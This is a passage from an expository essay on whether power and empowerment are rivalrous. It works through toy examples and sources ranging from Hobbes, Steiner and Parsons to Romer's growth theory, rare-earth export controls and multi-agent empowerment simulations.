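An agent can also reduce another's options without using anything up. Suppose there are sixteen places around a river. Sally's house and a well are on the near bank, and Bob's house and twelve other places are on the far bank. The sixteenth place is the only bridge. Sally and Bob can each reach all sixteen, so each has 4 bits of empowerment.

Bob then builds a gatehouse at Sally's end of the bridge and locks the gate. Sally loses access to fourteen places and can reach only her house and the well, which leaves her with 1 bit. Bob can reach all sixteen original places plus the gatehouse, so he has log2(17), or about 4.09 bits. If we also count the position of the gate as part of Bob's future, he gains up to one more bit, which is still much less than the three bits Sally lost.

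The same lock would do little harm elsewhere. If Bob locked a shop on the far bank, Sally would lose access to one place, and with it about 0.09 bits of empowerment. If there were a second bridge, she could use it when Bob locked the first. Locking a chokepoint does more harm because there is no other route, but it doesn't affect everyone equally. Bob's neighbours on the far bank lose access only to Sally's house and the well, so each loses about 0.19 bits.

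The number of places Bob can reach barely changes, but he may still want the gate for other reasons. He could charge a toll, since Sally would pay a good deal to reach fourteen places and he loses almost nothing by letting her through. In June 2026, Iran said it would seek fees from ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, in exchange for keeping them safe, CNN reported. But a toll raises money only if there is traffic, and by late October the tracking site hormuz.now counted about three commercial ships a day, compared with 85 before the crisis, in a conflict that had also brought a US blockade.

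The gate also lets Bob make threats. If Sally knows that he could shut it tomorrow, he can influence what she does today, even in matters unrelated to the river. This influence gives him some control over the future, so he gains more than the list of places he can reach would suggest. Sally still has 4 bits of empowerment if we predict that he will leave the gate open, but once he installs the lock she can guarantee only 1.

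Bob may also want the gate for safety. It keeps strangers away from his house, and while he holds it, nobody else can use it against him. Someone on the near bank has similar reasons to seize it first. Both can use the bridge, but only one can have sole control of the gate, so they could fight over it even if neither intends to close it.

### Weaponized interdependence

Much of the world economy runs through networks with a few central hubs. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, argue that states can exploit these hubs to deny adversaries access to the network, which they call the chokepoint effect, and to gather information from what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

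Farrell and Newman tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. They chose cases that differed in how far US jurisdiction extended and in whether the US had domestic institutions for using it, and the outcomes fitted their account. In the river example, Bob needs authority over the gate and someone to operate it.

Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are a recent example. Some of them are essential for the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026), citing the International Energy Agency, puts China's share at about 60% of magnet rare earth mining, 91% of refining and 94% of production of the main type of permanent magnet. The chokepoint is therefore more in processing than in mining.

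In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. In October it announced rules that also covered foreign products with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content. Baskaran (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, observed that the rules strengthened China's position before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. After the meeting, China suspended the October rules for a year. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to a second Global Rift article, but the April licensing rules remain in force.

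China has used this position to make threats as well as to restrict exports. In August 2025, its chief trade negotiator warned that it would restrict exports of these metals if the United States kept tightening its controls on advanced technology, as Richards and Hanacek recount in *Elemental Leverage* (2026). The policy briefing *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* argues that Beijing used licensing both to win concessions and to map its adversaries' defence industries. If so, its licensing had both of the effects Farrell and Newman describe.

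Restricting access to a scarce resource gives those cut off a reason to develop other sources. Western governments have spent billions on mines, refineries and magnet factories since April 2025, but Global Rift reports that all the projects planned outside China would meet less than a fifth of world demand for rare-earth magnets by 2035. Besides rare earths, China imposed controls on gallium and at least seven other materials between 2023 and 2026, according to Teer (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations.

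### Limits and locks

Some rivalry comes from physical limits, and some comes from a rule or a lock. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether removing the rule or lock would end the rivalry. If Bob opens the gate, Sally regains 3 bits of empowerment and he loses little besides his leverage. But if he burns a litre of petrol, no change of rules will bring it back.

Rare earths are limited both physically and by China's export licensing. A kilogram of refined metal in a missile can't also go into a car, and refineries can only process so much at a time. If China dropped the licence requirement, foreign buyers would regain many of their options long before anyone could finish a new refinery. The requirement is effective because refining capacity is limited, so buyers can't easily go elsewhere.

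Locking others out of a resource can also preserve it. In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and picked its apples slowly enough for them to grow back. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map, and each collected less than the agent with the beam.

The researchers then gave every agent a beam and changed the walls on the map. Rewards were most unequal when each region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard it. If one region was also richer than the others, the first agent to learn to do this kept its lead permanently. With extra entrances or no walls, learning early brought no lasting advantage. The beam was the same on every map, so the differences in inequality came from the chokepoints.

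In the main version of the game, each agent did better by using its beam to exclude others than by not using it, whatever the others did. But the group collected the most when seven of the twelve agents did not use theirs, and agents were worse off on average when all of them did.

A rule that limits everyone can avoid this. In the lake that holds 100 units, a quota of 10 per agent keeps the stock healthy and gives each of the five agents more than the 7 units it needs. In the lake that holds 56, a quota that keeps the stock healthy allows only 5.6 each, which is too little for any of them, so a rule can only decide which agents go without.

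## Is power relative, so that one agent's gain is always another's loss?

More petrol would help both Sally and Bob, and an open gate would help Sally without taking much from Bob. But two people can't both come first in a race, whatever resources or access they have. Some theorists hold that power is like first place, so that any gain in it means an equal loss for someone else. If they are right, nothing can remove the rivalry, not even plentiful resources and open access.

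### Power as an excess

In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), Thomas Hobbes argues that one man's power hinders the effects of another's, so power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. He applies this even to powers that don't look relative, such as strength, knowledge, riches and friends. He later compares life to a race in which the only prize is being in front and being overtaken again and again is misery.

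Suppose Sally can move a 40 kg weight and Bob can move a 30 kg one. On Hobbes's measure, her power is +10 and his is −10. These figures sum to zero whatever the weights, because each is the other with its sign changed. If both train until they can move 20 kg more, the figures stay the same. Yet each can now move a 50 kg boulder off the path, which neither could do before.

Hobbes's measure suits a tug-of-war, where only the difference in strength matters, but not the boulder, which nobody is pushing from the other side. His conclusion therefore needs the premise that people always use their power against someone else's. Hobbes himself describes an exception when he discusses charity. He says that nothing proves a man's power to him better than finding that he can achieve his own desires and also help other men achieve theirs.

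In *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, James Read (2012) points out that Hobbes's later book *Leviathan* defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good. Under this definition, one person's gain need not be another's loss. Hobbes still expected conflict, but Read attributes this to the conditions Hobbes described, in which goods are scarce and people have little reason to trust each other. Field (2014) also finds that Hobbes's concept of political power changed between his early and late works.

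Among present-day theorists, realists in international relations come closest to the early Hobbes. Robert Gilpin, whom Read quotes, accepted that two states can both get richer but held that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss. Read traces this view to the premise that a state's power is its ability to win a war. If exactly one side must win, the two sides' chances of winning add up to one, so power in this sense is constant-sum.

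Read also describes David Baldwin's objection that nobody can measure a state's power without specifying whom it is over and what it is power to do. A large army may be useless in a trade dispute, and two states can each become more able to influence the other. Read thinks we should neither dismiss nor embrace the realists' argument quickly, since the prospect of violence never quite disappears from politics.

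### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the modern vocabulary for relative advantage in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He divided the economy into a material part, where output can keep growing, and a positional part, where it can't. His examples of positional goods include paintings by old masters, beautiful landscapes, status symbols and leadership jobs. As people become rich enough to satisfy their basic needs, they spend more on competing for these goods and find growth disappointing. Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) quotes a recent paper that raises the same concern and adds that some of these contests are worse than others.

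In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reads Hirsch's positional goods as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least without a loss of quality. A beach house fits this description even if its owner cares only about the sea. Most later writers use the term more narrowly, for goods whose value to the holder depends on others having less of them, and this is the sense that matters for power. A beach house is scarce in the same way as the petrol in the drum, but the status it brings would disappear if everyone had one.

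Hirsch described competition for positional goods as a zero-sum game, but Tyssedal notes that this is only roughly right. The competition itself wastes time and money because, as Hirsch put it, "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". A suburb can also usually take a few more houses without being spoiled.

Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, restates an argument from 1999 that power is positional by nature. He imagines Robinson Crusoe's island after Friday arrives. If Robinson eats a fish, Friday consumes none of it, while a public good would benefit them both. But Robinson can give orders only if Friday takes them, so Pagano says that when Robinson consumes +1 of power, Friday consumes −1.

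National security can be both a public good and a positional good. It protects everyone in a country, but it may make the people of a rival country less safe by the same amount. Each side then has a reason to spend more, which Pagano warns can lead to a wasteful arms race.

Pagano's argument depends on treating power as something one person exercises over another. By this definition, Robinson had no power before Friday came, although he could build a hut, plant crops or sail round the island, and each new tool gave him more options. Pagano is right that nobody can command unless somebody obeys, but this doesn't show that Robinson's ability to sail must take anything away from anyone else.

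Gains and losses need not add up to zero even when one person commands another and their amounts of power do. Suppose Robinson would pay three coconuts for another hour of giving Friday orders, Friday would pay five to avoid it, and organising it costs Robinson one. Robinson gains two and Friday loses five, so together they are three coconuts worse off. Robinson still has reason to take the hour, because he counts the coconut he spends but not the five that the hour costs Friday. Pagano concludes that people produce too much of a positional good when those who bear the negative share, as Friday does here, cannot bargain over it.

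In *A Losing Game*, Drissen objects to calling positional competition zero-sum. In one example, Ana and Ben both want to lead their political party. If the job has been Ana's lifelong dream and Ben is only mildly interested, her gain from winning is larger than his loss. The gains and losses would cancel only if we ignored everything about the job except the status or power it confers, and Drissen argues that nobody can have status without something concrete that confers it, such as a job or a house. She suggests calling such contests win-lose, because one person can do better only if another does worse, but not necessarily by the same amount.

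### A prize and a swimming lesson

Suppose Sally and Bob compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner. Each can train beforehand at a cost of 20. If both train or neither does, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 on average. If only one trains, that person wins.

Now suppose they live by a lake and neither can swim. Lessons cost 20 per person, and being able to swim is worth 50 to each.

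| Who trains | Prize: Sally, Bob | Swimming: Sally, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Only Sally | 80, 0 | 30, 0 |
| Both | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

In both cases, each of them does better by training, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is that both train, and each ends up with 30. But in the contest they have spent 40 between them without changing their chances, and both would have been better off if neither had trained. With five contestants, each would have a one-in-five chance, worth 20, and would spend 20 on training, so the total cost of training would equal the value of the prize.

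Exactly one person wins the contest, but the payoffs add up to 100, 80 or 60 depending on how many contestants train, so it isn't constant-sum either.

The swimmers gain options as well as payoffs. Suppose each could reach four places along the shore, and swimming adds four islands with enough room for everyone. Each swimmer's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. Sally gains her bit whether or not Bob learns to swim, and teaching him doesn't reduce it.

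The same skill can be positional in one use and not in another. If the village hires its fastest swimmer as a lifeguard, extra lessons become part of a contest for one job, though they still help people reach the islands. Education works the same way. Drissen describes how a degree loses some of its value in the job market when more people hold one, and Hirsch argued that people then spend longer in education to get the same jobs. What they learn may still be useful to them, so the lost advantage over other applicants isn't the whole effect.

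Whether one agent's gain is another's loss also depends on the number of rankings. Read notes that if Sally considers herself better than Bob, and he considers himself better than her, both can be satisfied as long as nothing forces them to settle the question. Only one person can be the fastest swimmer in the village, but someone else may be the best singer. A single ranking that decides who gets everything else makes it much harder for both to be satisfied.

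### A law of conservation

The philosopher Hillel Steiner reached a similar conclusion about freedom without assuming that people care about rank. His law of conservation of liberty holds that people can take control of physical things from each other but cannot increase the total amount of control. *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) explains that, in his view, a person is free to do something if she possesses the physical things it requires, or would possess them if she tried. Freedom in this sense is close to having an option. Whatever one person possesses, others lack, so one person's freedom to act implies that others are unfree to do certain things.

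Steiner's argument assumes that possession is exclusive. He could defend this premise by dividing space finely enough that possession does exclude others. Bob and Sally can sit in the same room, but neither can put their body where the other's is.

The words "would possess them if she tried" cause more trouble. Suppose neither Sally nor Bob plans to use an empty park bench this afternoon. Either would have it if they went, so both are free to sit in the same place at three o'clock. If Bob then fences off the bench and keeps the key, Sally loses this freedom, but Bob is no freer to sit there than before.

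The law still holds if we count only what Sally and Bob could do together, because the bench has one place for one afternoon with or without the fence. But we can then no longer claim that Sally's loss is matched by a gain for Bob, and that match is what would make their freedom a matter of redistribution.

The law also requires someone to have whatever power the others lack. Two hostile neighbours might each stop the other from crossing a strip of land between their houses, so that neither can use it. Similarly, when Sally and Bob both flipped their switches at random, neither controlled the staircase lamp.

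After swimming lessons, Sally and Bob can both use the middle of the lake, which neither could use before, so their total freedom seems to have grown. Steiner could answer that only other people can make someone unfree, and nobody was stopping them from swimming. The total would then stay the same, but only because freedom in this sense leaves out skills and tools. Empowerment includes them, so even if this kind of freedom were conserved, it wouldn't follow that empowerment is.

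Ian Carter, who also measures freedom by the physical actions open to people, rejects Steiner's law. The abolition of slavery in the United States is a hard test for the law. In *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski observes that if anything could make a country freer, it would surely be freeing some 12% of its population. But he adds that the case would be simple only if abolition hadn't changed anyone else's freedom. Abolition took away the slaveholders' control over other people, so the change in total freedom depends on how we weigh that loss against what the enslaved people gained.

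One way of counting favours Steiner. Suppose a slaveholder could assign each of ten people to any of eight tasks every day, which gave him 3 bits of control over each person's day, or 30 bits in all. After abolition, each of the ten has 3 bits of control over their own day, so the total is still 30. But the count covers only those eight tasks, and free people can also leave, learn a trade or work together on something the slaveholder would never have allowed. Even if the total had stayed the same, it would matter greatly who held it. Steiner's book on rights is about justice rather than totals, and it opens, as quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*, with the words "We unavoidably restrict one another's freedom."

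### Power that a society can create

The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued against the idea that the total amount of power is fixed. In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills argued that a small class was gathering power in the United States at everyone else's expense. Parsons replied the next year that Mills had looked only at how a society divides its power and not at how it produces it. The dictionary entry *collective and distributive power* describes his distinction as one between A's power over B and the power A and B have together, which can grow when they cooperate.

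Read recounts that in 1963 Parsons explained how power is produced by comparing it to banking. If people deposit 100 in a bank and it lends out 80, the borrowers can spend 80 while the depositors still count on having their 100. The bank has created spending power, as long as the depositors don't all ask for their money back at once. Citizens likewise accept binding obligations, such as obeying laws, and trust the government to use the extra power for goals they share. Parsons's example was the New Deal, the 1930s expansion of the US government's role in the economy.

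Trust can also collapse, as in a run on a bank. Parsons thought this had happened during McCarthyism, the campaign of accusations against supposed communists in the 1950s, and that it had reduced the total amount of political power. He accepted that power could be zero-sum. If nobody creates new power, one person can gain it only from another, as in an economy that has stopped growing.

The larger lake in the previous section, which can supply 50 units of fish every round, can serve as a test. If five people each take 12 units a round, they empty it in the third round. Suppose they appoint a sixth person as warden, with the power to limit the total catch to 50 units a round. If the warden takes 7 units, which is what each person needs, the other five get 8.6 each. The five give up some control over how much they catch, but they can now eat every round.

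Now suppose the warden takes 15 units and leaves the others 7 each. The total catch is still 50, so the community as a whole is just as capable as before, but the warden has taken the entire surplus.

Read's main criticism is that Parsons can't tell these two cases apart. Parsons explains how the power of a whole system grows, but not what this does for the people in it. Read compares him to an economist who can track national income but can't say anything about the typical household. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's idea to explain the first states, around 3000 BC. He concluded that they created enormous new power, but that most of their inhabitants probably lost by it because they couldn't escape. *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) argues more broadly that Parsons mostly set aside the questions that mattered to the theorists he was attacking.

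These criticisms concern who benefits from new power. They don't show that the total is fixed, since the lake fed everyone under either warden and nobody once it was empty. Read concludes that power is variable-sum, meaning that people can gain it together, lose it together or take it from each other. He adds that an account of shared gains must say which individuals gain. But it shouldn't require that nobody loses, because this would rule out any reform that took any power from the most powerful people.

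Only one candidate can win an elected office, but Mark Haugaard, whom Read discusses, argues that democratic rules increase the total power in a system because the loser can compete again. Someone who loses a violent struggle may lose for good. Read points out that this advantage depends on the losers having a real chance next time, so it weakens if the same group loses every election.

### Power to and power over

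Part of the disagreement is about what "power" means. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined it in 1957 as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Read observes that B doesn't have to lose under this definition, since a good teacher has this kind of power over a pupil. But researchers who used the definition looked for power in conflicts, where they could see who won, so they found it only where someone lost.

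Steven Lukes went further in 1974 and defined the exercise of power as affecting someone contrary to their interests, which makes it always harmful. In 2005 he changed this to affecting people's interests "whether positively or negatively", and called the harmful kind domination. Hannah Arendt instead reserved the word "power" for what people can do by acting together. Read thinks both approaches separate conflict from cooperation too sharply, because most relationships contain both.

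The question is clearer if we distinguish power to do things from power over someone. Power to do things includes being able to swim, build a hut or roll a boulder. Power over someone is control over what that person does. Peter Morriss, another theorist in Read's survey, treats power as an ability to do things and says that it is never constant-sum in itself, though sometimes one person can gain it only if another loses it. Read replies that the important question is how one person's power over others affects what those others can do.

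Part of the answer follows from information theory. Suppose Sally decides each Saturday whether to work. Let W be what she wants to do, O what Bob tells her to do, and C what she does. If W and O are independent, then

I(W; C) + I(O; C) ≤ H(C) ≤ 1 bit.

The first term measures how much her wishes determine her choice, and the second how much his orders do. A choice between two actions has at most one bit of uncertainty, so her wishes and his orders together can't carry more than one bit of information about it. The more of this choice one of them controls, the less the other can control. If Sally always obeys, Bob controls the whole bit and her wishes make no difference.

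Control over another agent's choices is rivalrous with that agent's own control of them, but it is not constant-sum. Sally and Bob can share at most one bit of control over Sally's choice, and they may have less. If Sally secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to follow her own wishes or Bob's orders, each of them has only about 0.19 bits, and the coin determines most of the rest.

The inequality doesn't apply if Bob always tells Sally to do what she already wants. She then gives up nothing by obeying, but he also has no power over her in Dahl's sense, because she would have done the same without him.

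People can also gain power to do other things by giving someone else control over a choice. Suppose Bob mends Sally's roof on Sunday in return for swimming lessons on Saturday. Each gives up control of one day and gains control of one of the other's, so their total control over days is unchanged. But Sally now has a dry roof, and Bob can reach the islands. The fishermen made a similar bargain with the warden, though theirs was riskier because a warden is harder to dismiss.

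Power to act on the world can also be rivalrous when it depends on something scarce, like petrol. But it need not be, and knowledge is the clearest example because people can share it without using it up. So one agent's gain is not always another's loss. Pagano's argument holds for command and Hobbes's for direct opposition, but neither covers every gain in what an agent can do. The power-scarcity theorem, a later result about Turner's POWER, also depends on how the agents' payoffs are related.

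The two kinds of power can still be hard to separate, because someone who can move things can also move them into another person's way. Suppose only Sally trains, so she can shift 60 kg while Bob can still shift only 30 kg. She could now roll the 50 kg boulder against his only door and shut him in. If he is sure she won't, his empowerment is the same as before. But the empowerment he can guarantee himself if she is hostile has fallen to zero, even though all she has done is get stronger.

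If Bob trains too, he can shift 50 kg and push the boulder away once she has gone. His safety then depends on his own strength, not hers, so her gain in strength need not be his loss. But if she stays and leans on the boulder, they are pushing against each other, and only the difference in their strength matters, as Hobbes said.

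## Which options can agents share or enlarge?

If Sally and Bob both push the boulder the same way, their strengths add up instead of cancelling. After training, she can shift 60 kg and he can shift 50 kg, so together they could clear a 110 kg boulder that neither could move alone. Both would then be able to use the path.

### A gate for two

Suppose Sally and Bob live in a walled yard with four places in it, and there are twelve more places outside. The only way out is a gate too heavy for one person to lift. While it is shut, each can reach four places, so each has 2 bits of empowerment. If they lift it together and it latches open, each can reach sixteen places, so each has 4 bits.

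If the latch breaks, either of them can still walk out while the other holds the gate up from inside, but they can't both be outside. We can see the difference by counting the ways the two of them could be arranged at the end of the day.

| Gate | Places each can reach | Arrangements of the pair | Bits for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Raised, and one must hold it | 16 | 112 | 6.8 |
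| Raised and latched | 16 | 256 | 8 |

Of the 112 arrangements, 16 have both Sally and Bob inside, 48 have only Sally outside, and 48 have only Bob outside. Lifting the gate gives Sally and Bob new options with or without the latch, but without it they also have to settle who gets to use those options.

These figures assume that the other person helps. Sally can still guarantee herself only 2 bits of empowerment, because Bob can refuse to lift. When he held the gatehouse on the bridge, he lost almost nothing by shutting her out. Here, if the latch works, he loses 2 bits of his own by refusing, so he has a good reason to help. If the latch is broken, the one who stays inside gains nothing by lifting and will probably want something in return, such as a turn outside tomorrow.

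### Teams

The last column of the table treats Sally and Bob as a single agent. Clements and Polani did the same with simulated Ultimate Frisbee players in *Empowerment as a Generic Utility Function for Agents in a Simple Team Sport Simulation*. In Ultimate Frisbee, teams pass a flying disc, and whoever holds it must stand still. They put two teams of two on a 20 by 20 grid and left out scoring, so the players' only goal was to keep their options open.

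The simulation had no randomness, so a player's empowerment depended only on how many states it could reach. A player in the open could reach 25 squares in three steps, or 4.64 bits. A player with the disc could throw it to any of the other 399 squares, or 8.64 bits. Each player chose the action that led to the most reachable states for itself and its teammate.

The players moved away from the edges and from each other, and fetched the disc when it landed nearby. If they looked at least three steps ahead, they also passed to each other. Only one player can hold the disc, and a player who has thrown it can't take it back until someone else has thrown it. The thrower therefore loses its 399 options for a while, but passing can still be worthwhile for a team that counts the catcher's options too.

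Clements and Polani acknowledge that the game favours this behaviour, because there are many more ways to throw than to move. Although the players assumed that their opponents would stand still, the same rule led them to intercept the other team's passes, since catching the disc gave them more options whoever had thrown it. The two teams still competed for the disc, even though teammates pooled their options.

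In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) points out that a group of agents isn't guaranteed the benefits of a team if each seeks only its own empowerment, and suggests that such agents may compete, dominate each other or not communicate at all. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also considers altruistic agents, which act to increase another agent's empowerment.

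Even when agents enlarge each other's options, the new options may be worthless. In Belikov's example, two agents take turns sending messages. Suppose there are sixteen possible messages and Bob has a different fixed reply to each. Sally can then choose which reply she hears, which gives her 4 bits of empowerment, and Bob gets the same when he starts. They could continue indefinitely without doing anything useful. Belikov adds that if replying used up scarce energy, one agent might stop replying and so reduce the other's empowerment.

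### Useful neighbours

Neighbours can increase an agent's empowerment without meaning to. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) looked for conditions in which two agents both gain from being near each other.

In their first experiment, the researchers put two agents on an 8 by 8 grid whose opposite edges joined up. Each agent had a rigid body covering one or more tiles, often in an L shape, and moved one tile at a time. A move failed if it would have made the bodies overlap. Each agent sensed its own position, which takes 6 bits to describe, and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's position. Each sensor bit had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random value. The researchers varied the number of position bits the agents shared, and they varied the body shapes to change how much the agents got in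 each other's way.

Empowerment rose with the amount of shared information whenever the agents could collide. It also rose with body size up to a point, but the researchers report that in other runs it fell when the bodies were so big that the agents collided most of the time. Bodies of unequal height and width did significantly better than symmetrical ones. Collisions or shared information alone brought no gain.

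These gains were tiny, since no value in the experiment exceeded about 0.016 bits, and they depend on how the researchers measured empowerment. They used what they call blind empowerment, which gives the agent one mix of actions for all situations and ignores what the agent knew before it moved. If an agent steps north from an unknown tile on a grid without edges, it could end up anywhere, so its new position gives no information about its action, and blind empowerment is zero for an agent on its own.

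Collisions change this because they leave evidence of which way an agent moved. An agent that goes north is more likely to finish just below its neighbour than one that goes south, since it stops there if the neighbour blocks its way. Only an agent that senses where its neighbour is can detect this evidence, which explains why the gain needed both collisions and shared information.

An agent that knew its starting tile and had perfect sensors would have 2 bits of empowerment from its four moves alone, and a neighbour could only get in its way. The experiment therefore shows that neighbours can help an agent that has lost track of its position, but not that being near others is empowering in general.

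In the second experiment, each agent occupied one tile of a larger grid and moved at random. The agents no longer sensed their own position, only how crowded four areas around them were. The researchers varied the number of agents and tested three sensor ranges. At every range, empowerment was lowest when the grid was nearly empty or nearly full, and highest somewhere in between.

An agent alone on this grid senses the same emptiness whatever it does, and a surrounded agent can't move. At densities in between, the other agents serve as landmarks that let an agent sense the effects of its own movements. The researchers also calculated a version of empowerment that lets the agent choose a different mix of actions for each thing it senses. With this version, the best density depended on the sensor's range, whereas with the blind version it was the same for all three ranges.

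In the third experiment, agents acted on their own empowerment. The researchers scattered 1,000 agents over a 100 by 100 grid, and each could sense only how many others were in the 7 by 7 square around it. The first million moves were random. After that, each agent moved towards the neighbour count that had come with the most empowerment so far, and the researchers updated the empowerment figures after every further million moves.

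The agents formed dense clusters, membrane-like rings around a packed centre, regular patterns of holes, and groups that alternated between high and low density. Empowerment sometimes rose quickly as one of these structures formed, probably because the structure reinforced the behaviour that had produced it. But every such structure eventually gave way to another.

Capdepuy and colleagues conclude that maximising one's own empowerment may be a good drive towards collaboration. Their experiment supports this only weakly. They calculated empowerment from the pooled experience of all the agents, so an increase doesn't show that agents at the edge of a cluster gained along with those in the middle. The pooled empowerment also stayed below 0.007 bits after the increases.

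*Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) proposes using cars that seek empowerment to reduce congestion for everyone. A car stuck behind a slow one can reach few different states, so these cars have a reason to avoid jams.

### Plans that anyone can copy

Boulders and gates require people to act together, but some options can spread without joint action, as with the swimming lessons. Suppose Sally draws a plan for a small boat that can reach the same four islands. She can give Bob a copy, and a boat raises either person's empowerment from 2 bits to 3 without their having to swim.

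The economist Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on goods like this plan. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) contrasts a design with the ability to add. The ability to add is rivalrous because it belongs to a person, who can't be in two places or solve many problems at once, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. A design can be used in any number of places at once, costs almost nothing to copy compared with creating it, and outlives its creator. By this standard, Sally's plan is non-rivalrous, but her sailing skill is rivalrous, even though teaching Bob to sail doesn't make her any worse at it.

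Romer illustrates the consequences with a firm that makes computer disk drives. It spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers then produces 100,000 of them a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output to 4 million, and the firm doesn't need a second design. If the firm had also spent twice as long on the design, and this had produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce 6 million, so doubling all the inputs would triple the output.

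Better designs can therefore increase what people can do even if the supply of raw materials stays the same. Romer notes that iron oxide was once useful for making pictures only as a pigment, but by 1990 people were coating plastic tape with it to record video. But each boat needs its own planks, so if there is only enough wood for one, Bob's copy of the plan won't get him to the islands.

Romer notes that the owner of a computer program can stop others from using it by encrypting it or by relying on a legal ban on copying. If Sally likewise locks her plan in a drawer, Bob stays at 2 bits, although he could have 3 without Sally losing any places.

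Without the lock, the plan might not exist. Romer argues that most designs come from firms seeking a profit, and a firm that charged only what it costs to make each drive would never recover the cost of the 10,000 hours spent on the design. Some exclusion gives firms a reason to create options that others can use later. This justifies only some locks, and public funding can also pay for designs, as in Romer's example of basic research.

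### Hoarded data

Any number of firms can use the same data at once, such as medical records or driving data, as Jones and Tonetti (2020) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. They compare this to a world in which every car worker could use the whole industry's machines at the same time.

Their simplest model describes firms that make self-driving cars and learn from the trips their customers take. Let Y be the data from one firm's trips, N the number of firms, and α the weight of a firm's own data relative to everyone else's. If each firm uses all of its own data and a fraction z of the others' data, then the useful data it has is

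D = [α + (1 − α)zN] Y.

With ten firms and α = 1/2, each firm has 0.5Y of data if nobody shares and 5.5Y, or eleven times as much, if everybody does. If doubling the data raises output by about 7%, sharing lets each firm produce about 30% more with the same workers, counting the data from the extra trips.

Firms may still refuse to share data, because a competitor with better data could take their customers. Similarly, suppose Sally has a map to a buried chest of 100 coins. The map is non-rivalrous, since she can still use it after giving Bob a copy. But the chest is rivalrous, so if they both dig and are equally likely to find it first, her expected gain falls from 100 coins to 50.

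Jones and Tonetti find that when firms own data, they may share too little of it and do too little to protect their customers' privacy. If consumers own the data instead, they can sell it to many firms while holding back what they want to keep private. In the numerical example, this came close to the best possible outcome under a broad range of assumptions. However, the model leaves out some ways firms can use data against the people it describes, such as charging them more or refusing to insure them.

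### A bigger pie

Agents can also increase the supply of a rivalrous resource. Suppose Sally and Bob each have 11 litres of petrol, which is enough for eight options, or 3 bits of empowerment. They then find more, which gives Sally 19 litres and Bob 35. Her empowerment rises to 4 bits and his to 5, although her share of the petrol falls from a half to about 35%.

Growth like this may not last, because a larger supply gives agents more reason to fight over it. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) models two agents who each own a share of a pie. In every round, each agent either adds a fixed amount to the pie or tries to take a fixed fraction of it from the other. If both try to take, neither succeeds and the pie stays the same size.

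Suppose a contribution adds 10 units and a successful grab moves one-sixteenth of the pie. An agent with share s gets 10s from her own contribution, since she owns only that share of what she adds. If the pie's size is P, a grab is worth (P + 10)/16 to her, whatever the other agent does. With equal shares, contributing is worth 5, so grabbing becomes the better choice once the pie is larger than 70. A pie that starts at 5 grows to 25, 45, 65 and 85, and then stops growing because each agent does better by grabbing, even though both would be better off if they kept contributing.

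Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that even patient agents can't avoid this by threatening to punish anyone who grabs. An agent who grabs a larger share can defend it by continuing to grab, so the other can stop the pie from growing but can't win back what it lost. As the pie gets bigger, a grab is worth more, but the growth that the grabber gives up stays the same. Eventually one agent prefers to grab, and because both can foresee this, the threat doesn't work earlier either.

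If Sally starts with three-quarters of the pie, Bob stops contributing first, because he gets only a quarter of whatever he adds. Both contribute until the pie reaches 45 units. Sally then contributes alone while Bob takes another sixteenth of the pie each round, until the pie reaches 85 and each has half. Sally's slice grows from about 34 units to 42.5 over those rounds, so continuing is in her interest even though her share falls.

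These results depend on the rules, especially the rule that an agent can always defend what it has taken. In the model, one possible remedy is an institution that makes grabbing harder as the pie grows. Experiments with people point in a similar direction. In *Does the paradox of plenty exist?*, Leibbrandt and Lynham (2025) found that, without regulating institutions, groups with large resource pools cooperated less than groups with small ones.

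### When only the share matters

Whether Sally should mind her falling share of the petrol depends on what she needs it for. If she needs ten litres to reach a hospital, her 19 litres are enough however much Bob has. But if she and Bob are bidding petrol for the only house on the lake, he can outbid her with his 35 litres, although she could have matched him when they had 11 each.

International relations scholars have argued for decades about which of these cases describes states. Neoliberal institutionalists assume that states care mainly about absolute gains and expect them to cooperate, while structural realists assume that states care about relative gains and expect conflict. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, uses a model to argue that states' concern for relative gains can come from the constraints they face rather than from what they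 want.

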